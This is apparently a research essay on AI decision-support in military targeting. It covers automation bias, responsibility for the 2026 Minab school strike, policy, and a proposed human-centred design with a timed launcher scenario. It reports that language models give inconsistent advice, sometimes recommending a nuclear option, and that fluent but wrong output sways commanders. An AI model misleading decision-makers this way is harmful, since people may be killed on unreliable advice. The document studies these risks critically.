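The table assumes 20 reviewers, the size of the team in the XVIII Airborne Corps exercises that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe. The daily rates are Katrina Manson's figures for Maven before and after it had language models. The hourly rate is a 2025 goal for targeting decisions, reported in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026).

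| Targets to review | One person checks each | Three people check each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 a day | 28.8 minutes | 9.6 minutes |
| 5,000 a day | 5.8 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | 1.2 minutes | 24 seconds |

The three people might be an analyst, a lawyer and a commander. These times are generous in assuming that all 20 work around the clock and do nothing else. If the team worked in two 12-hour shifts, every figure would halve. But staff could dismiss many targets at a glance and spend longer on the difficult ones. A force could also hire more people, but keeping 28.8 minutes per target at 5,000 a day would take 100 reviewers, and part of the software's appeal is that it needs fewer people.

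Sources disagree about how long reviewers spend on AI recommendations. Ringquist and Thompson repeat reports that the Israeli military in Gaza took 20 seconds or less to treat its AI systems' output as recommendations for lethal strikes. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Ringquist and Thompson also mention a reported error rate of 10% and a list of about 37,000 people. If both figures are right, the list contained about 3,700 mistakes, which reviewers had to find among about 33,300 correct entries.

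Haste probably makes automation bias worse. Holbrook's participants deferred to the machine more often when they were unsure, and people with less time to examine the evidence are usually less sure. But none of these experiments is known to have varied only the time limit. The nine-country survey made its trials harder by changing both the time limit and how much of the aircraft people could see.

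Klaus argues in *Transcending weapon systems* that once software sets a quick pace, people come to see it as normal, and an officer who stops to check a result may also face pressure or even bullying from colleagues. He offers no measurements, but such pressure is easy to imagine in a team with 72 seconds per target, where one person's careful check delays everyone else.

### A human face and a fluent voice

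People often attribute human qualities to machines. Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, draws on a psychological theory that gives three reasons. People know much more about humans than about machines, so they explain a machine's behaviour in human terms. They also do this more when they badly need to understand or predict the machine, or when they are lonely. All three reasons could apply to a soldier at war. Designers sometimes encourage the habit because it makes people more willing to accept a machine and cooperate with it. Johnson acknowledges that much of his discussion is speculative because there are few unclassified military studies.

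Holbrook and colleagues found that a machine's physical presence and humanlike appearance made little difference to its influence. In the university sample, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. Online, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid that talked and made facial expressions, and in 68.9% with a plain machine that spoke the same lines. Even when the machine showed its verdict in a text box, they changed their answers in 65.1% of disagreements. The responsive speech therefore seems to have mattered more than the face, though it added only 3 or 4 percentage points.

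Language models can add fluent speech to almost any military tool. Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now often look plausible, which makes them harder to catch. A well-written paragraph about why the launcher must be genuine could persuade a commander more effectively than a yellow box on an image. The advisers in the Holbrook, West Point and moral trade-off experiments did not argue their case at length, so those results may underestimate the influence of a language model. *Robots in the moral loop* cites a 2023 study by Krügel and colleagues which found that ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice still influenced people's judgement. Current models can also recommend a nuclear option on one attempt and not on the next, so the advice that sways a commander may depend partly on chance.

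### When advice widens the choice

Software can also help people notice what they would otherwise miss. French and Lindsay propose using AI as an "option generator", which would challenge assumptions and suggest several courses of action without choosing one. They discuss Haditha, Iraq, where US marines killed 24 unarmed civilians in 2005 after a bomb killed one of their own. Kevin Mullaney and Mitt Regan found that the marines had missed visual cues, including that a civilian car was riding too high to be full of explosives. A program might have pointed out such cues without recommending a course of action.

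There is a little evidence that hearing more than one recommendation broadens people's thinking. In *Robots in the moral loop*, about a third of the cadets ended up protecting civilians more than they had at first, and only one protected them less. After the second recommendation, more of them gave a duty to protect civilians as the reason for their choice. But the advice about civilians always came last, so the order may have caused the shift.

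A decision aid can also cause officers to overlook an option by leaving it out. The War on the Rocks commentary treats this "triage trap" as a separate problem from automation bias. Training officers to doubt recommendations may reduce automation bias, but it will not alert them to a drone pass that nobody has proposed.

### Moral deskilling and practical wisdom

All these experiments measured single decisions or short series of them. Moral deskilling, the loss of judgement through lack of practice, would take months or years. The philosopher Shannon Vallor warned in 2013 that automation could morally deskill soldiers.

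The argument comes from Aristotle, who distinguished practical wisdom (*phronesis*) from technical skill (*technē*), which produces something according to fixed rules. Estimating the blast from a bomb takes technical skill, but realising that families will be home at that hour, and that this should change the plan, takes practical wisdom. Ringquist and Thompson argue that if "we become just by doing just acts", as Aristotle wrote, then officers who keep accepting a program's answer train themselves not to deliberate, even if every answer is right.

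They connect this with *akrasia*, Aristotle's term for weakness of will. An officer may know that they should check a recommendation properly and still accept it because it is quick and probably correct. But they do not want officers to reject the software, and say that someone who routinely ignores useful tools lacks prudence.

French and Lindsay compare moral judgement with navigation. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring students to learn navigation by the stars, then restored the requirement after the fleet reported that the skill was a useful backup and helped sailors recognise when GPS was malfunctioning. Officers who still practise moral judgement might similarly notice when software recommends something wrong. The comparison is reasonable, but a navigator can check the ship's position against a chart, and officers have no equivalent reference for checking whether a strike is excessive.

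*Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* discusses the work of Sigurd Hovd, who puts more of the blame on institutions. Cadets will give the approved answer if their academy rewards them for it, whether or not they have lost any ability. If he is right, removing the software would not solve the problem.

*Assessing Algorithmic Influence In Military Education* describes officer cadets at Hungary's Ludovika University of Public Service who spent a semester making decisions in an ethics simulation that used a language model. Some learned to use phrases such as "proportionality" that the program seemed to reward but that did not suit the situation. Others gave more thorough reasons over time and referred to the simulation when explaining decisions in later field exercises. These are classroom observations without a comparison group, and the article does not report how many cadets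 responded in each way.

The case for moral deskilling therefore rests mostly on argument. The flight-simulator studies measured lapses in attention while people were using an aid, not a loss of ability that remained after they stopped. *Robots in the moral loop* reports one long-term comparison, in which cadets who had worked with a robot gave almost the same first answers after three months as those who had worked with a person. But the robot had mainly helped them with intelligence and checking targets, and the study compared their choices, not how well they reasoned.

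## Who is answerable for a decision that software helped to shape

Suppose the commander in the launcher case orders a strike on the software's advice, the launcher turns out to be a decoy, and six people die in the apartment block. Their families might want to know who deserves blame, which is a question of moral responsibility. They might want a court to punish someone or make the state pay, which depends on legal liability. They might also want the armed force to explain what happened and why, and it may have a duty to do so even if nobody is to blame.

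Kate Devitt, a researcher at the University of Queensland, sets out the usual conditions for moral blame. A person's actions must have caused the harm, or contributed significantly to it, and must have been faulty. Someone who foresees harm and does nothing to prevent it is reckless, and someone who never considers a probable harm is negligent. Both are faults, even if the person meant no harm. The person must also have understood the situation, been able to intervene and been free to decide.

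### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine shaped the decision. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004 for machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose such a weapon kills civilians by mistake. Its programmers could not predict what it would learn, and perhaps warned the buyer about that. The commander sent it out but did not choose the target. Sparrow argues that the machine itself cannot be held responsible either, so nobody is answerable for the deaths.

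Decision-support software can raise this problem even though a person approves each strike, because that person may not meet the conditions for blame. A commander who sees the word "launcher" and no sign of doubt does not understand the situation, and an officer with 72 seconds per target has little chance to intervene. Devitt argues that people who cannot engage critically with an AI system's output are not informed enough to be responsible for the result, even if they are formally "in the loop". The Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, notes that a responsibility gap can be large or small. Software that only advises may therefore leave a partial gap, especially when several people each make a small mistake.

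### Blame for the last person in the chain

The opposite worry is that people will blame the wrong person. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, an operator can take the blame for a system's failure, which protects the people who designed or bought it.

Devitt expects that the public will demand punishment after an incident and that operators will receive most of it. Armed forces often blame atrocities on "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make decisions. She adds "cooked apples", decent people whose institution put them where they could not act well. Some of these people may stop caring about their work, and others may feel guilty about things they could not control.

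An older case shows how blame can fall on people in the middle of an organisation. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had nominated the building as a target in the belief that it was a Yugoslav arms agency, and the CIA's maps and databases still showed the embassy at a former address. The CIA later dismissed one mid-level officer and reprimanded six other employees. They may have deserved punishment, but many more people had approved the target using databases that nobody had kept up to date.

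### Responsibility for trusting the tool

Critics of the responsibility gap argument reply that commanders remain responsible for choosing a tool and deciding how far to trust it. Devitt cites Miller's argument that commanders must understand the purpose, capabilities and limits of the weapons they use, and must apply tighter controls where there are many civilians. The same reasoning applies to software that recommends targets. Ignorance normally excuses people, but not if they kept themselves ignorant. A commander who never asks whether the software checks the age of its data can deserve blame for that, even if the final approval looked reasonable.

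This reply closes much of the gap, but it often moves responsibility above the commander, because an officer may have to use whatever system the defence ministry bought, at whatever pace headquarters sets. The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work Devitt uses, distinguishes genuine accidents from *systemic collateral damage*, which results from an organisation's rules, procedures and training. She thinks armed forces often mistake systemic damage for accidents. Like Erskine, she also thinks organisations can be moral agents. An armed force can change its procedures and compensate victims, which may matter more to their families than whether it can feel guilt.

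Records could help to separate these levels. If the software logged what it displayed and how long each reviewer looked at it, investigators could tell a careless officer from one who never had a chance to notice the mistake. But the log would do little for the public if the armed force kept it secret.

### What is known about the Minab strike

On the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The fullest account of the cause is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry.

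The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 schoolchildren, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to Shalev (2026) in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Early reports gave higher figures, and Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist who distrusted them because they all came from the Iranian government. The two later counts are close enough that the approximate death toll is no longer in serious doubt.

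The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike by late September. President Trump first blamed Iran and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. But in March a preliminary military inquiry had called the strike a "targeting mistake" based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report cited in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*. In May Admiral Cooper had acknowledged that the inquiry "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

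The evidence about AI is much thinner. The officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected the system to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain this expectation. Maven had also cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

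No public evidence shows that an AI model mistook the school for a military building. American intelligence had classified the site as a military compound years earlier, and staff entered it into Maven with that label. It was later recommended as a target for the first day, but nobody has said publicly whether an algorithm or a person recommended it, or whether a language model played any part. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* also lists over-reliance on AI among the causes, but it too is a Bloomberg story that repeats the investigation's findings, so it does not independently confirm them.

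Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) presents Minab as an example of what happens when old intelligence is fed into systems designed to turn it into decisions faster. This fits the officials' account. The Belgrade bombing shows that old data can cause such a mistake without AI, so the software may instead have changed how many chances people had to catch it.

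### What each part of the chain could have known

The people who maintained the target database had years to correct it. The school grounds had belonged to the neighbouring naval base until 2015. By 2017 new walls and entrances separated the two, and a satellite image from 2018 showed painted walls and a soccer pitch. The school had a website, and online maps labelled it. At least one American intelligence analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, seven years before the strike, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. No procedure took this information to the people choosing targets.

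Software cannot be morally at fault, but the people who built and bought Maven could have found out whether it checked the age of its data. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government was mainly responsible for data quality, and that users of such tools often come to a different understanding from the one in the contract. Some Palantir employees work inside CENTCOM's headquarters, so the company at least had a chance to learn what staff expected. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was evidently possible, although it might not have caught this error.

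The analysts and targeting staff who prepared the strike could have looked at a recent image or an ordinary online map. If they believed that Maven would warn them about old data, they probably took the lack of a warning as reassurance, which would be an error of omission. Their hurry makes the mistake easier to understand but does not remove their duty to verify.

The name of the officer who approved the strike is not public. That officer could have asked when someone had last checked the site and whether a specialist in civilian harm had reviewed it. How much blame the officer deserves depends on what the file contained, and accounts of that differ. Officials cited by Bloomberg described an old entry for a Revolutionary Guard facility. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that, according to the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran,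 American forces relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true, but if someone had recently connected a commander with the building, the staff had a new reason to examine it closely.

The timing is also uncertain. Fox News and The Week mention reports of two strikes about 40 minutes apart, but a munitions specialist consulted by Stewart and Ali for *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* thought the images suggested simultaneous or nearly simultaneous strikes on the school and the compound. If the strikes were 40 minutes apart, somebody may have been able to see the result of the first and stop the second. The launch crew probably knew the least, since crews normally work from coordinates that others have approved.

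Senior leaders had made the mistake more likely. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut staff on the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, and CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had chosen to leave them out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. It is uncertain whether a review would have identified the school, though mapping the civilians near a target was part of the teams' job. The leaders who removed this check and demanded a very fast campaign could have foreseen that more errors would get through. On the available evidence, Minab looks more like what Crawford calls systemic collateral damage than a pure accident.

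### Whether the law can reach anyone

In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It concluded that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the United States had "intentionally targeted" the school building. In the passages he quotes, however, the mission describes the attack as wilful only in the sense of reckless. It found that American forces aimed at the building without properly checking what it was, which is different from knowingly attacking a school.

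Lawyers disagree about whether any individual could be criminally liable for the US strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that recklessness may be enough even if no leader meant to strike a school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* adds that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of recklessness or intent. *Minab revisited* (2026), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, doubts that the strike meets the standard of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court. It describes Article 92 of American military law as a more realistic basis for prosecution, because a prosecutor would need to prove only that someone had a legal duty and culpably neglected it.

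Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, ask which person should be liable when AI leads people into a targeting mistake: the programmer, the procurement officer, the operator, the commander or a superior. They say this is hard to answer under existing law, and Minab shows one reason. The mission attributes awareness of the risk to "the US", but different people may have known different parts of it. An analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed, planners knew they were in a hurry, and senior officials knew how few civilian-harm staff remained. A prosecutor has to prove what one defendant knew or intended, and possibly nobody knew enough to be convicted.

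A state can be answerable even when no individual is guilty. Under international law it owes reparation for violations by its armed forces, whichever officer made the mistake. So Minab is not a clear example of a responsibility gap. People made every decision that the public knows about, and the government that employed them can pay, though the case mainly lacks an explanation.

Hegseth promised in March to share the truth "when we have it". Officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's report had been nearly complete for months, and Hegseth's advisers told staff that they intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. Officially, the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. It had still not published the findings in late November. Shalev said the UN investigators had written to Washington three times without a reply.

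Congress may force the Pentagon to disclose more. The House committee's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks to compel the report's release. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days begin only once the Pentagon considers the report complete.

### What the rules require of human judgement

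The main American policy on human judgement is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in 2023. It requires the designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not say how much judgement is appropriate or require a person to approve every target. The directive concerns weapons, so it mostly does not cover software that recommends targets for people to strike by other means.

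Users of such software still have the ordinary legal duty to verify targets, and they cannot delegate it to an algorithm. But the Pentagon's current priority is speed. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) quotes Hegseth's aim of creating an "AI-first" force and removing bureaucratic barriers. Some of those barriers may be the checks that give human reviewers time to exercise judgement.

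Britain's 2022 policy on military AI called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This wording is about as flexible as that of the American directive. British plans for autonomous targeting would now loosen the human role in selecting targets. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) warns about the consequences for human control and civilian casualties, and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. That criticism also applies to software that only advises, because a ministry cannot explain harm it does not record.

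International commitments are broader but weaker. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed in a non-binding resolution that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. Talks in Geneva have concentrated on autonomous weapons, and no treaty on these weapons is in force. Scharf and Bazzy criticise this focus as too narrow because decision-support tools such as Gospel and Lavender also raise difficult questions.

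An American-led declaration from 2023, endorsed by more than 50 states, covers decision support. It says states should train the people who use military AI to understand its limits and avoid automation bias. Such training might have corrected CENTCOM staff's expectations of Maven, but the declaration has no means of enforcement. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, signed a declaration affirming human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not sign, though their leaders had agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is narrow but covers the worst case.

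### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon raised the question of whether a supplier may limit how an armed force uses its software. Anthropic restricted two uses of Claude, arguing that current AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance of Americans is incompatible with democratic values. It did not object to most military uses, including intelligence analysis and planning.

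The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. Its officials said they did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, that existing law and policy already governed such matters, and that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Hudson cites a later Reuters report that Palantir had to remove Anthropic's technology from Maven.

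The Pentagon's argument about democracy has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not a company's directors. But a supplier may know more than its customer about how its product fails, and companies often attach conditions to what they sell. Neither of Anthropic's restrictions would have prevented the Minab strike, because people approved the target. A restriction to address that kind of mistake would have to cover how people use recommendations, for example by requiring someone to check the date of the intelligence. Suppliers will rarely be able to enforce such a condition on classified networks, but stating it would make it harder for a commander to claim that nobody had explained what the software did not check.

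## What a human-centred system would have to contain

A person can have the final say without exercising any judgement. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* warns that a human at the end of an automated process may be "ornamental", and that people defer to machines more under stress, which is normal in war. A human-centred system therefore needs features that make real judgement more likely.

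Nine such features come from three bodies of work. Johnson's framework includes tiered ethical overrides, dissent logging, trust calibration, audit trails and training for the particular context. The details given here, such as who may lift which limit, are one way to build them. Research on *meaningful human control* adds a limit on what the software may do. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines such control as people making all the moral decisions, with the time and information to do so. The machine may still carry out moral decisions that people made beforehand. Interface design supplies the other three features: options shown side by side, visible uncertainty, and a record of the user's own judgement before any advice appears.

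A human-centred system has to deal with two kinds of automation bias. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, call the bias *weak* when people follow software without looking at evidence that contradicts it, and *strong* when they have seen that evidence and follow the software anyway. The Patriot crews that shot down allied aircraft in 2003 had noticed that some of their displays were wrong but still accepted the system's classification. Better displays might prevent the weak form, but they would not have helped those crews much.

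### Questions the software may not answer

Some military systems already operate under a stated limit. Goalkeeper, a naval defence system, can fire by itself, but navies use that mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where targets are clear and falling debris does less harm. Van Diggelen and colleagues call the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably its *moral operational design domain*. For some systems no such conditions exist, which amounts to a ban on using them.

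Decision-support software would need a similar limit on the questions it answers. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports a panel in The Hague where van Diggelen suggested that software may calculate safety or mission effectiveness, but a person must decide how much of one to give up for the other. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross gave a legal reason for this. Software that detects the shape of a tank has not judged whether attacking the tank would be lawful at that moment, and provides only a technical stand-in for one part of that judgement.

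In the launcher case, the software could report how long a drone pass takes and how many people the apartment block usually holds. It would not answer whether six deaths are excessive or whether to strike. For political leaders, the excluded questions might include whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success. Renic thinks this question seems suited to a calculation of probabilities but is not.

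The limit is meant to stop a commander from handing over the moral choice, and it adds almost no delay in a crisis. But it is easy to evade. An officer who cannot ask "should we strike?" can ask the system to rank the options by expected deaths, and will get a recommendation that counts every death equally. Goalkeeper is evidence that navies can restrict a system by place and type of target, but that is much simpler than restricting a language model by the meaning of a question.

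### Options side by side

Recommending a single strike encourages the commander to answer yes or no. Van Diggelen told the panel that software could instead present the pros and cons of each course of action, so that users would be more critical and could catch mistakes.

One case from his own work with colleagues suits such a display. Taliban fighters are shooting at American soldiers from the roof of a small apartment building, and nobody knows whether families are inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, approach and shoot at the fighters directly, or withdraw. Each option has different effects on the soldiers' safety, any civilians and the threat from the Taliban. A table with a row for each option and a column for each type of effect would show these differences without adding the columns together.

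The evidence for this feature is indirect but fairly good. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that automation bias tends to increase when an aid recommends a specific action instead of supporting analysis. Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales said at the panel that people have fewer chances to notice an error when software selects the action than when it only detects objects, because several people see a detection before anyone acts on it.

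The order and wording of side-by-side options can still influence a commander, and too many columns would be hard to read in a hurry. In the launcher case, reading the comparison might take 90 seconds. This and the other safeguard times below are assumptions, because actual times would depend on the software and the staff.

### Doubts and gaps on the main screen

The display should also state how uncertain each fact is and what nobody has checked. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend building in *defeaters*, signals that a result may be wrong. An *undercutting* defeater questions the data behind a result, as a warning that the intelligence on the Minab school was years old would have done. A *rebutting* defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as a report that decoy launchers were seen nearby last week. They think rebutting defeaters counter automation bias better because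 they show users the contrary evidence directly.

An experiment in medicine suggests that these signals belong on the main screen. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), ambulance nurses worked with software to sort patients in a simulated pandemic. Resources were too scarce to follow every medical guideline, so the nurses had to make moral choices under time pressure. The software could show its level of confidence, which observations had influenced it and why it favoured one decision over another. The nurses made little use of these explanations during the task, although afterwards they called them useful. The researchers suspect time pressure or too much trust in the software. A commander with 12 minutes would probably not open an extra panel to read such explanations, so the main screen has to show the doubt in plain words, such as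 "four in five chance of a real launcher" and "nobody has counted the people in the block tonight".

This requirement mainly addresses weak automation bias. The requirement can fail because software can list only the gaps its designers thought of, and because people learn to ignore warnings that appear too often. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that too many defeaters would overload users or become a formality, and they leave the right number to further research. Reading the facts and gaps might take a minute.

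### The commander's own judgement first

The commander could enter a first choice, a reason and a level of confidence before the software shows any comparison. If the commander's final decisions differ from these first choices mainly when the software favours something else, an investigator can see how much the commander defers to it.

In several of the experiments on machine advice, participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, and many still deferred when the adviser disagreed. None of these experiments included a group that saw the advice first, so answering first may still reduce deference, even though it does not prevent it.

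Commanders could also become attached to what they have written and resist good advice. Recording their confidence along with their choice might reduce this, since an officer who has entered "60% sure" can change course with less embarrassment. The entry might take 45 seconds, but it is the easiest safeguard to skip in a hurry because officers must complete it before they get anything from the software.

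### Limits and who may lift them

An override can be a person's rejection of a recommendation or a rule that stops one from going ahead. For stopping rules, three tiers would cover most cases:

- *Warnings.* The commander can dismiss one by giving a reason. An example is an image that is more than an hour old.
- *Limits.* Only a superior outside the headquarters can lift one. In the launcher case, let the limit be 5 expected civilian deaths per strike.
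- *Prohibitions.* Nobody can lift one during an operation. The ban on attacking civilians deliberately belongs here.

Each tier guards against a different failure. A warning is for inattention, and a limit brings in someone who is not in the same hurry as the headquarters. A prohibition protects against poor judgment throughout the chain of command. The prohibition would be stricter than Arkin's design, which lets a human override a legal prohibition in an extreme emergency.

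People must still be able to correct the facts behind a stop. If a database still lists a building as a hospital years after the hospital closed, an officer should be able to show that it closed and have someone else confirm it. Otherwise the staff would learn to work around the system.

Holding fire should require no permission. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that if an organisation demands a long justification from anyone who departs from a recommendation, disagreeing becomes harder and the software's output becomes the default. An officer who must fill in a form to refuse a strike but can approve one with a tap is under pressure to approve. Asking for the same justification for either decision would remove that pressure, though it would slow down the easy cases.

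American commanders worked under casualty cut-offs for years, so the middle tier and its weaknesses are familiar. A superior may grant every request, as Gersten remembers General Austin doing, and analysts may lower an estimate from 6 deaths to 5 to avoid the call. The call might take two minutes, longer than any other safeguard in the launcher case.

### Dissent logs and audit trails

A dissent log lets analysts, lawyers and others record their disagreement and their reasons before the decision. It gives a junior officer a way to object without interrupting a superior, and gives investigators a record of what people already suspected. At Minab, the log would have helped only if it had shown the people choosing targets the analyst's 2019 note about the site.

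Medicine has a similar problem when a doctor and an AI system disagree. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe one approach in the debate, which is to ask when the doctor is justified in deferring to the system. An officer who follows the software over a colleague's objection could likewise use a military log to explain why deferring was justified. If people expect a superior to hold the log against them, they may write nothing, or write only to protect themselves. Collecting comments in the launcher case might take 45 seconds if the advisers type while the commander reads.

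The audit trail is broader. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it stores what the screen displayed, which version of the data lay behind it, who entered what and how long each step took. Software can keep the trail automatically, so it takes none of the commander's time. But the trail cannot record thought, so ninety seconds on a page may have been spent on careful reading or on a phone call.

Whether a record changes behaviour depends on what people are held accountable for. Linda Skitka and her colleagues found that participants made fewer errors of both commission and omission when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were accountable for a separate tracking task. An armed force that used its audit trail to find slow officers could therefore worsen automation bias, whereas using it to establish whether targets had matched their files would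 give officers a reason to check.

The trail should also report the results of decisions to the people who made them. The nurses who worked with van der Waa and colleagues felt in control when the consequences of a decision appeared quickly, but less in control and less responsible when they appeared much later. A commander who never learns how many people died in the apartment block is in a worse position still. Regularly reporting results alongside the officers' own recorded reasons would also make it harder for them to blame the software, a concern the Australian Army Research Centre raises.

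### Matching trust to reliability

Trust calibration addresses both automation bias and algorithm aversion. The simplest version van der Waa and colleagues describe is a count of how often the software was right in similar past situations. Suppose the launcher model was right in 180 of 200 cases in open country but only 7 of 10 beside tall buildings. The commander would see that the software is less reliable beside tall buildings, but that ten cases are too few to say by how much.

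A general claim that a system is accurate 90% of the time would hide this and might carry more authority than it deserves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 experiment in which 84 students read identical reasoning and rated it as more objective and rational when they thought it came from an expert system.

Longer explanations can increase misplaced trust, so they are not a reliable substitute. Experience is not enough either. In a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions from an AI system made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate.

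Counting the software's past successes requires investigating what happened, which armed forces often do not do. Without those investigations, the display would have to show that the software's record is unknown, which is useful for a commander to know. The same figure may affect Johnson's flexible foxes and doctrinaire hedgehogs differently, so a display that helps one officer judge how far to trust the software may mislead another. Reading one line takes a few seconds and can fit within the minute for facts and gaps.

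### Practice without the system

To guard against moral deskilling, training should include whole exercises with the system switched off, as well as exercises in which it gives bad advice or fails to flag something important. The last kind matters because Mosier and colleagues found that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems the automation had not flagged.

Direct evidence that such practice preserves moral judgement is lacking. The American navy's return to teaching navigation by the stars is an encouraging precedent, though it concerns a technical skill. Training can fail if cadets learn which phrases please the instructor, or if exercises are too calm to teach them anything about deciding under pressure. The training takes hours or days of a busy staff's time, but none of the commander's 12 minutes.

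### The launcher case in 12 minutes

The steps that need the commander's attention add up as follows.

| Step | Time |
| --- | --- |
| Reading the facts, doubts and gaps | 1 min |
| Recording a first judgement | 45 s |
| Comparing the options | 1 min 30 s |
| Answering a question that challenges the first judgement | 1 min |
| Collecting dissent | 45 s |
| Asking a superior to lift the limit | 2 min |
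| **Total** | **7 min** |

The question in the fourth row comes from what Jovchevski and colleagues call a *reflection machine*, a tool that asks users why the software reached a result, what else could explain the facts and what the software may have overlooked. The tool does not give a verdict of its own.

If the commander finished all seven minutes of safeguards before ordering the drone pass, the drone would report at minute 15, three minutes too late. Steps meant to protect careful judgement would then remove the best chance to find out whether the target was real. The drone has to leave by minute 3 to give the commander one minute to consider its report.

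Letting the commander order the drone pass before completing any form leaves time for the other safeguards within the eight minutes. The pass harms nobody, and the commander can still decide to strike or hold fire while it is under way.

| Minute | On the screen | What the commander enters | What the log keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0:00 | A four in five chance of a real launcher, the model's record beside tall buildings, the age of the image, and a note that nobody has counted the people in the block tonight | An order for the drone, by 1:00 | The data displayed and the time of the order |
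| 1:00 | A blank form, with the comparison still hidden | A first choice, a reason and a level of confidence | The entry, which nobody can edit later |
| 1:45 | Three unranked options, with expected deaths near the launcher and in the city: strike now (6 and 0), wait for the drone (3.6 and 2.4), never strike (0 and 9.6). The strike command is locked because 6 exceeds the limit of 5 | The consideration that matters most | The figures and the time spent on them |
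| 3:15 | A question, such as "Why would a crew park a real launcher here?", and the best evidence for a decoy | A short answer | The question and the answer |
| 4:15 | Comments from the analyst and the legal adviser | A reply to any objection | Every comment, with its author |
| 5:00 | A request to the superior, with the comments attached | The reasons for a strike if the drone confirms the launcher | The superior's answer and any conditions |
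| 7:00 | The drone's position | Nothing | Any new information |
| 9:00 | The drone's report and a list of what has changed | A final decision, by 10:00 | The decision and how it differs from the first choice |

Suppose the superior agrees to a strike only if the drone confirms the launcher and the expected toll stays at 6 or below. If the drone finds a decoy, or the launcher has gone, there is nothing to strike. If it finds a real launcher but also a crowd in the street that raises the expected toll above 6, the approval lapses and the command locks again. The commander would then have two minutes left, which is only enough time for another call.

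Between minutes 7 and 9, the officers don't need to enter anything on the screen. This gap may be as valuable as any of the forms, because it is the only time they can talk to each other without typing.

The schedule still adds two minutes of delay, one before the drone leaves and one after it reports. If the launcher is equally likely to leave at any moment, this delay raises the chance of losing it from 25% to 30%. That adds about 0.5 expected deaths in the city, but it also means fewer strikes, which prevents about 0.25 expected deaths near the launcher.

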